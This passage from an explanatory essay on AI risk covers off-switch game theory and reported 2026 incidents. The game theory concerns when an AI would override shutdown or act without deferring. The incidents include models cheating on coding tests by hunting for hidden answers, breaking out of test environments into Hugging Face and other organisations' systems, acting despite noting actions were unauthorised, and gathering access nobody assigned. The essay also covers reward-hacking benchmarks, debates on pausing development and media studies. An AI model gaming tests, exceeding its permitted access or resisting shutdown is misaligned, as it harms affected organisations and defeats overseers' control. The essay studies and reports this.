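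The paper likened waiting for the person's decision to gathering free information, which never makes an ideally rational agent worse off on average. I. J. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967, two years after he proposed the intelligence explosion. Neth disputes the comparison because a robot that defers also gives up the choice. Suppose Rob, an AI assistant, is 90 percent sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel, where her benefit could be anything from −10 to 90. If there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer won't reflect what she wants, Rob does better by booking without asking. People mishear, lie and deceive themselves more often than that. The threshold is so low because a bad booking would hurt Alice only a little, while a mistaken "no" could deprive her of a large benefit.

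Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask if Alice's answers are unreliable, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But designers would then have to specify the robot's beliefs about human preferences correctly, which is presumably as hard as specifying the preferences themselves. This is the most damaging criticism, because the model was meant to spare designers that task. Neth also doubts that real AI systems would always value information. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading.

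Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considered programming errors. In Carey's example, the machine's reward function has a 10 percent chance of containing a plus where there should be a minus. In half of those cases, the machine ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. That lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the game can ever yield. A shutdown command that the machine can't override solves this, unless the machine can avoid reaching the point where the command works. An off switch is meant for cases when something else has gone wrong, so a guarantee that it will work is of little use if it fails when there is a bug.

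Russell later helped to weaken another assumption. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the AI and the person each some information that the other lacks. In one example, only the AI can tell which version of an operating system some code was written for, and only the person knows which version the computer runs. Always asking has an average payoff of 1, while running older code without asking and checking only newer code has an average payoff of 1.75, because old code does little harm on the wrong system. Even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI's only goal is to help, the best plan sometimes has the AI act without giving the person a chance to switch it off. Giving the person more information can even make the AI defer less.

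A weaker version of the original idea still holds. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found that, when people are imperfect, an AI will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though uncertainty isn't enough by itself. These arguments concern machines that choose by calculating expected value, and Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously works that way.

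### Reward hacking in current models

Evidence about current models comes mostly from tests of reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tools and tasks and counted how often they used an exploit, such as leaked information, instead of doing the work. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used one 13.9 percent of the time and GPT-4o 0.9 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never did, and both completed more than 86 percent of the tasks, so avoiding exploits did not seem to hurt their performance.

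A score of zero might only mean that the tasks were too easy to be worth cheating on. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested coding models on 145 problems with clear requirements and nine with ambiguous ones, and found far more reward hacking on the ambiguous ones. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less often as they improved, but the results don't rule out that hacking had moved to harder tasks instead of becoming rarer.

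*Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) supports that suspicion. It gave leading coding models hard problems they had not seen before, after researchers had closed the usual routes to the answer. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some looked through the project's history for the official fix, some tried to recover deleted records, and some searched the whole computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the program. Most attempts came on the hardest problems. The study attributes the searching to a habit models learned in training environments where such searches did turn up the answer. It didn't test OpenAI's GPT models, for technical reasons.

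Given the three studies, a low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is poor evidence of what a model will do when it is stuck. Cheating also makes models harder to test. According to Nolan, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR couldn't confidently measure its abilities.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names attempts to look up the answers as a primary cause, and illustrates reward hacking with the ten-year-old boat race. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many agents already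 had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, also during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave it to them. Anthropic at first mainly blamed this error, since Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In October, Anthropic reported milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), including some in which Claude got around restrictions on data, and judged the effects minimal.

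Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, disagreed with the many headlines saying that AI had gone rogue. He told Nolan that OpenAI's models had followed the goal they were given "in the cleverest way" they could think of, and he saw no sign that they had pretended to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

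Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, goes further and calls the idea of rogue AI contradictory, because it requires a machine that has general intelligence but can't see when an instruction has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps running into trouble can step back and ask whether it makes sense, but Archer argues that language models only continue the story they are in, so the incidents show the limits of their intelligence.

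This is a good description of an agent that keeps attacking a company for an answer it already has, but it is less convincing as reassurance. OpenAI's records show agents remarking that what they were about to do was probably unauthorised, and then doing it anyway. A machine also doesn't need general intelligence in Archer's demanding sense to do serious damage.

*The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the same facts as a textbook case of the danger behind the paper-clip story. It argues that because companies train models to succeed at tasks, the models learn to pursue success as a goal and to favor whatever helped them succeed before. On this view, the explanation that "it was only doing its task" describes the danger. Yoshua Bengio also saw a worsening trend, telling Nolan that recent models were much more inclined to "cheat, lie, and scheme". The falling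 rates among Anthropic's models in *EvilGenie* suggest that the trend doesn't hold for every developer or every kind of task.

The claim that the models never left their task also needs qualification. Ó hÉigeartaigh was speaking a day after OpenAI's disclosure. A month later, OpenAI reported that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun to collect access and information that might be useful to the whole group. These agents were still a long way from deciding that people were in their way, but they had taken up goals that nobody had given them. OpenAI could at least identify the models responsible and cut off their access. As Nolan points out, it could not have done that with a model that had copied itself somewhere nobody could find it.

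## Could development be stopped, and what did readers think?

The surest way to avoid losing control of a runaway AI is not to build one. Hutson told WhoWhatWhy that preventing the singularity was probably technically easy, since people could stop using computers, but they don't want to.

### Why stopping is hard

Hutson gave several reasons development would continue. Companies were making a lot of money from AI and stood to make far more if it could invent medicines or trade well in the markets. Governments did not want to fall behind other countries. Researchers were curious about what they could do next, and new results brought them grants, tenure and respect. People also liked what AI gave them, so few wanted to shut it down.

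People want AI for these reasons, but governments restrict many things that people want. Coordination is a harder problem. Hutson said that no country would pause if it knew that others might not, because the others could then dominate the world with their AI. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the same reasoning to companies. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

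Suppose two countries can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3.

These numbers assume that racing alone is a country's best outcome. A country that fears losing control of an AI built in a hurry might value racing alone at only 2. It would then prefer to pause if the other country paused, and to race if the other raced. If the other pauses with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* on average and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so pausing is better when *q* is above one half. Good enough evidence that the other side has paused would therefore persuade this country to pause, whereas in the first game only a penalty for racing would work, even with complete trust. Hutson's pessimism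 is therefore most convincing about governments that don't believe in the danger.

By July 2026, 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They agreed with Hutson that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They thought the world lacked the means to slow down together and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, though they did not ask for a pause.

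Hutson also said that even with a treaty, someone in a bedroom could create a self-improving AI. That argument is less convincing for the most capable current models, which take enormous computing power to train. The risk would become serious if somebody found a method that needed much less. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues against ruling out an extraordinary international effort, because political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

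In a passage quoted in MetaFilter's *Can We Stop Runaway A.I.?* thread, Hutson also asks why researchers who fear catastrophe keep working towards it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who later worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, told him that ever more powerful AI would arrive "regardless of what I do", so he tried to make its development go as well as possible. Any one researcher's choice may indeed make no difference, but if all of them reason this way, they help make the prediction come true.

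### Yudkowsky's airstrikes

Another passage quoted on MetaFilter describes what shutting everything down might take. Its extreme example is Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in Time. He called for an international ban on large training runs and for readiness to enforce it by bombing rogue data centres from the air, and he accepted that this might lead to "a full nuclear exchange". In the first game above, a credible threat of such an airstrike could make racing alone worth less than pausing.

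The proposal follows fairly directly from Yudkowsky's belief that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so if he is right, it is the lesser disaster. To someone who shares Hanson's estimate of well under one percent, the proposal risks a war to prevent something that almost certainly won't happen. A nuclear power might also doubt that anyone would carry out the threat, and a government could start a war over an ordinary data centre it mistook for a forbidden one. After reading the quotation, one MetaFilter commenter asked whether it was really the machines we should worry about.

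### AI as the next stage of evolution

Schechtman raised an idea from the article, that AI is another stage in human evolution. Hutson called this "one way to look at it". He said that an AI that surpassed us, maintained itself and reproduced would fit many definitions of life, and that it might drive us extinct, deliberately or as a side effect. Humans would then be obsolete, he added, insofar as something that might have inherent value can be called obsolete.

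We call a tool obsolete when something else does its job better. The main objection to calling people obsolete is that they don't matter only because they do a job well. "Next stage" also suggests an improvement, but natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies of itself, good or bad. The paper-clip machine would count as our successor if it built copies of itself, even though it would have replaced everything we value with paper clips. A commenter on MetaFilter similarly objected to ranking species by intelligence, arguing that chimpanzees are much smarter than humans at being chimpanzees.

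Even if a future full of happy, conscious machines would be a good one, as someone could still argue, that wouldn't justify killing the people alive now to bring it about.

### Slowing down in 2026

Three years after the article, the heads of leading AI companies were openly discussing a slowdown. Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Altman and Musk responded favourably.

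Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wanted regulation to change the incentives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions. The second game depends on that kind of evidence.

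On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks very substantial because leading US companies rarely lead one another by more than a few months.

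Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. Research continued while the training run waited, which probably explains most of the difference between six weeks and three days. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead over competitors through a delay that hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives.

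Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI capabilities. This seems a smaller sacrifice, but it applies to every new frontier model, not just one. Lifland estimated that keeping the rule throughout a rapid takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

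Amodei suggested that the law should require a longer wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently support Lifland's figures. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher, comparing the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

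Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wanted to slow AI development but called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Hutson's article makes the same point about national security. Lifland disagreed and wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

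Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access who check whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. Evaluators could eventually help companies show one another that they had slowed development, though the evaluators don't slow it themselves.

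Hutson's prediction that no country would pause alone has held so far. But Anthropic accepted a delay without waiting for its competitors, so competition doesn't rule out every unilateral step, though it seems to limit how large such steps are.

### Readers of the article

The few readers who wrote about the article online are not a representative sample of the public. One had read The New Yorker long before she became interested in AI safety, and tried to imagine coming across the article as a philosophy student in New York. She doubted it would have changed her research interests much, but added that maybe it would have. She noticed that the article named some important people in the field but didn't cite the sources she would have looked up.

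The MetaFilter thread was livelier and mostly hostile. In its most popular comment, which 110 people marked as a favourite, a reader wrote that the stock market is already a paper-clip maximiser, which will "absolutely murder you and the planet to make a line go up". Several others also thought corporations were the real danger. Hutson's own first reason for thinking that AI development would be hard to stop was profit, so these comments are less of an objection to him than they seem.

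Other commenters called the article hype. One with some knowledge of the field thought the main danger was that managers would believe the hype and replace workers with software that couldn't do their jobs. Another, who had worked on language software for about 23 years, considered the new models extremely useful but thought the excitement was producing false hopes and misplaced fears.

One commenter was angry that the article seemed to treat AI as inevitable and ignored the power of government. This reader cited lawsuits over cigarettes and official reviews of plane crashes, and proposed a board that could take away a software engineer's certification. Someone else replied that the world had thousands of AI laboratories and that no country would want to lose an arms race. A third expected China to regulate AI heavily for its own political reasons. The first commenter had a point, since safety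 rules can reduce harm in one country even if they don't stop development everywhere.

The article's most persistent defender had not read it at first because of the paywall, and did not feel worried about superhuman AI. This commenter argued that trusting experts means listening to them even when your intuition disagrees, and cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome for humanity. Another reader then posted the full question, which was conditional on machines reaching human-level intelligence at some point. Someone who gave that only a 50 percent chance would put the overall risk from such machines at 2.5 percent, which is still alarming if the outcome is extinction.

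Critics also questioned Hutson's choice of experts. Some objected to his including Yudkowsky at all, and one complained that he left out Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who are known for criticizing existing AI systems. The complaint about Bender and Gebru is more useful than the general charge of hype, because their views would have changed the article's balance.

### How news coverage changed

The editors of Asterisk also counted an essay in the Financial Times as part of the "vibe shift" they noticed. They named The New Yorker but not Hutson's article, so their remark is evidence of a change in the press, not of the article's influence.

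Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) measured that change on a much larger scale in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They then used software to label the kinds of situation described in 49,120 sentences about AI. For example, the verb "warn" indicates a warning, usually with a speaker and a topic.

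The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, and the share with at least one expression of danger or risk rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. That works out to an increase from about 50 such articles a month to about 380, so most of the growth came from the greater volume of coverage rather than a darker tone.

The tone did change, though, with warnings becoming three times as common relative to other kinds of statement. Two people read 400 of the sentences about danger, half from each period. The share presenting AI as the source of the danger rose from 35 to 64 percent by one reader's count and from 31 to 67.5 percent by the other's. Much of this concerned fraud and other misuse, but vague references to the dangers of AI also roughly doubled.

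The study can't show that ChatGPT caused all of this. The second period runs to 31 May 2023, so it includes the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. The researchers also left out sites that require a subscription, and The New Yorker was not among the 18 sites they studied.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another complaint on MetaFilter was that sensible worries about AI "get trampled over by what can only be described as eschatological fantasies". In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature similarly urged people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

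In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

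In the first experiment, reading headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such threats by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, though these should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from those harms. In the third experiment, ratings for immediate harms rose by 0.12 points, but the increase was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

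One result did favour the complaint. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after the same adjustment. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, did not reproduce the drop. Across all its groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

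This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but it doesn't cover months of such headlines. People can also worry about both kinds of risk at once, while money a regulator spends on one can't be spent on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) looked at wider evidence and found the complaint largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown.

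News coverage of AI's harms was also mostly about risks other than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms reported in 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. About 51 percent covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 33 percent covered legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only about 7 percent covered existential risks. The model's classifications were imperfect, and a count of articles can't show which ones ministers read, but given the size of the gap, fear of extinction probably had not crowded present harms out of the news.
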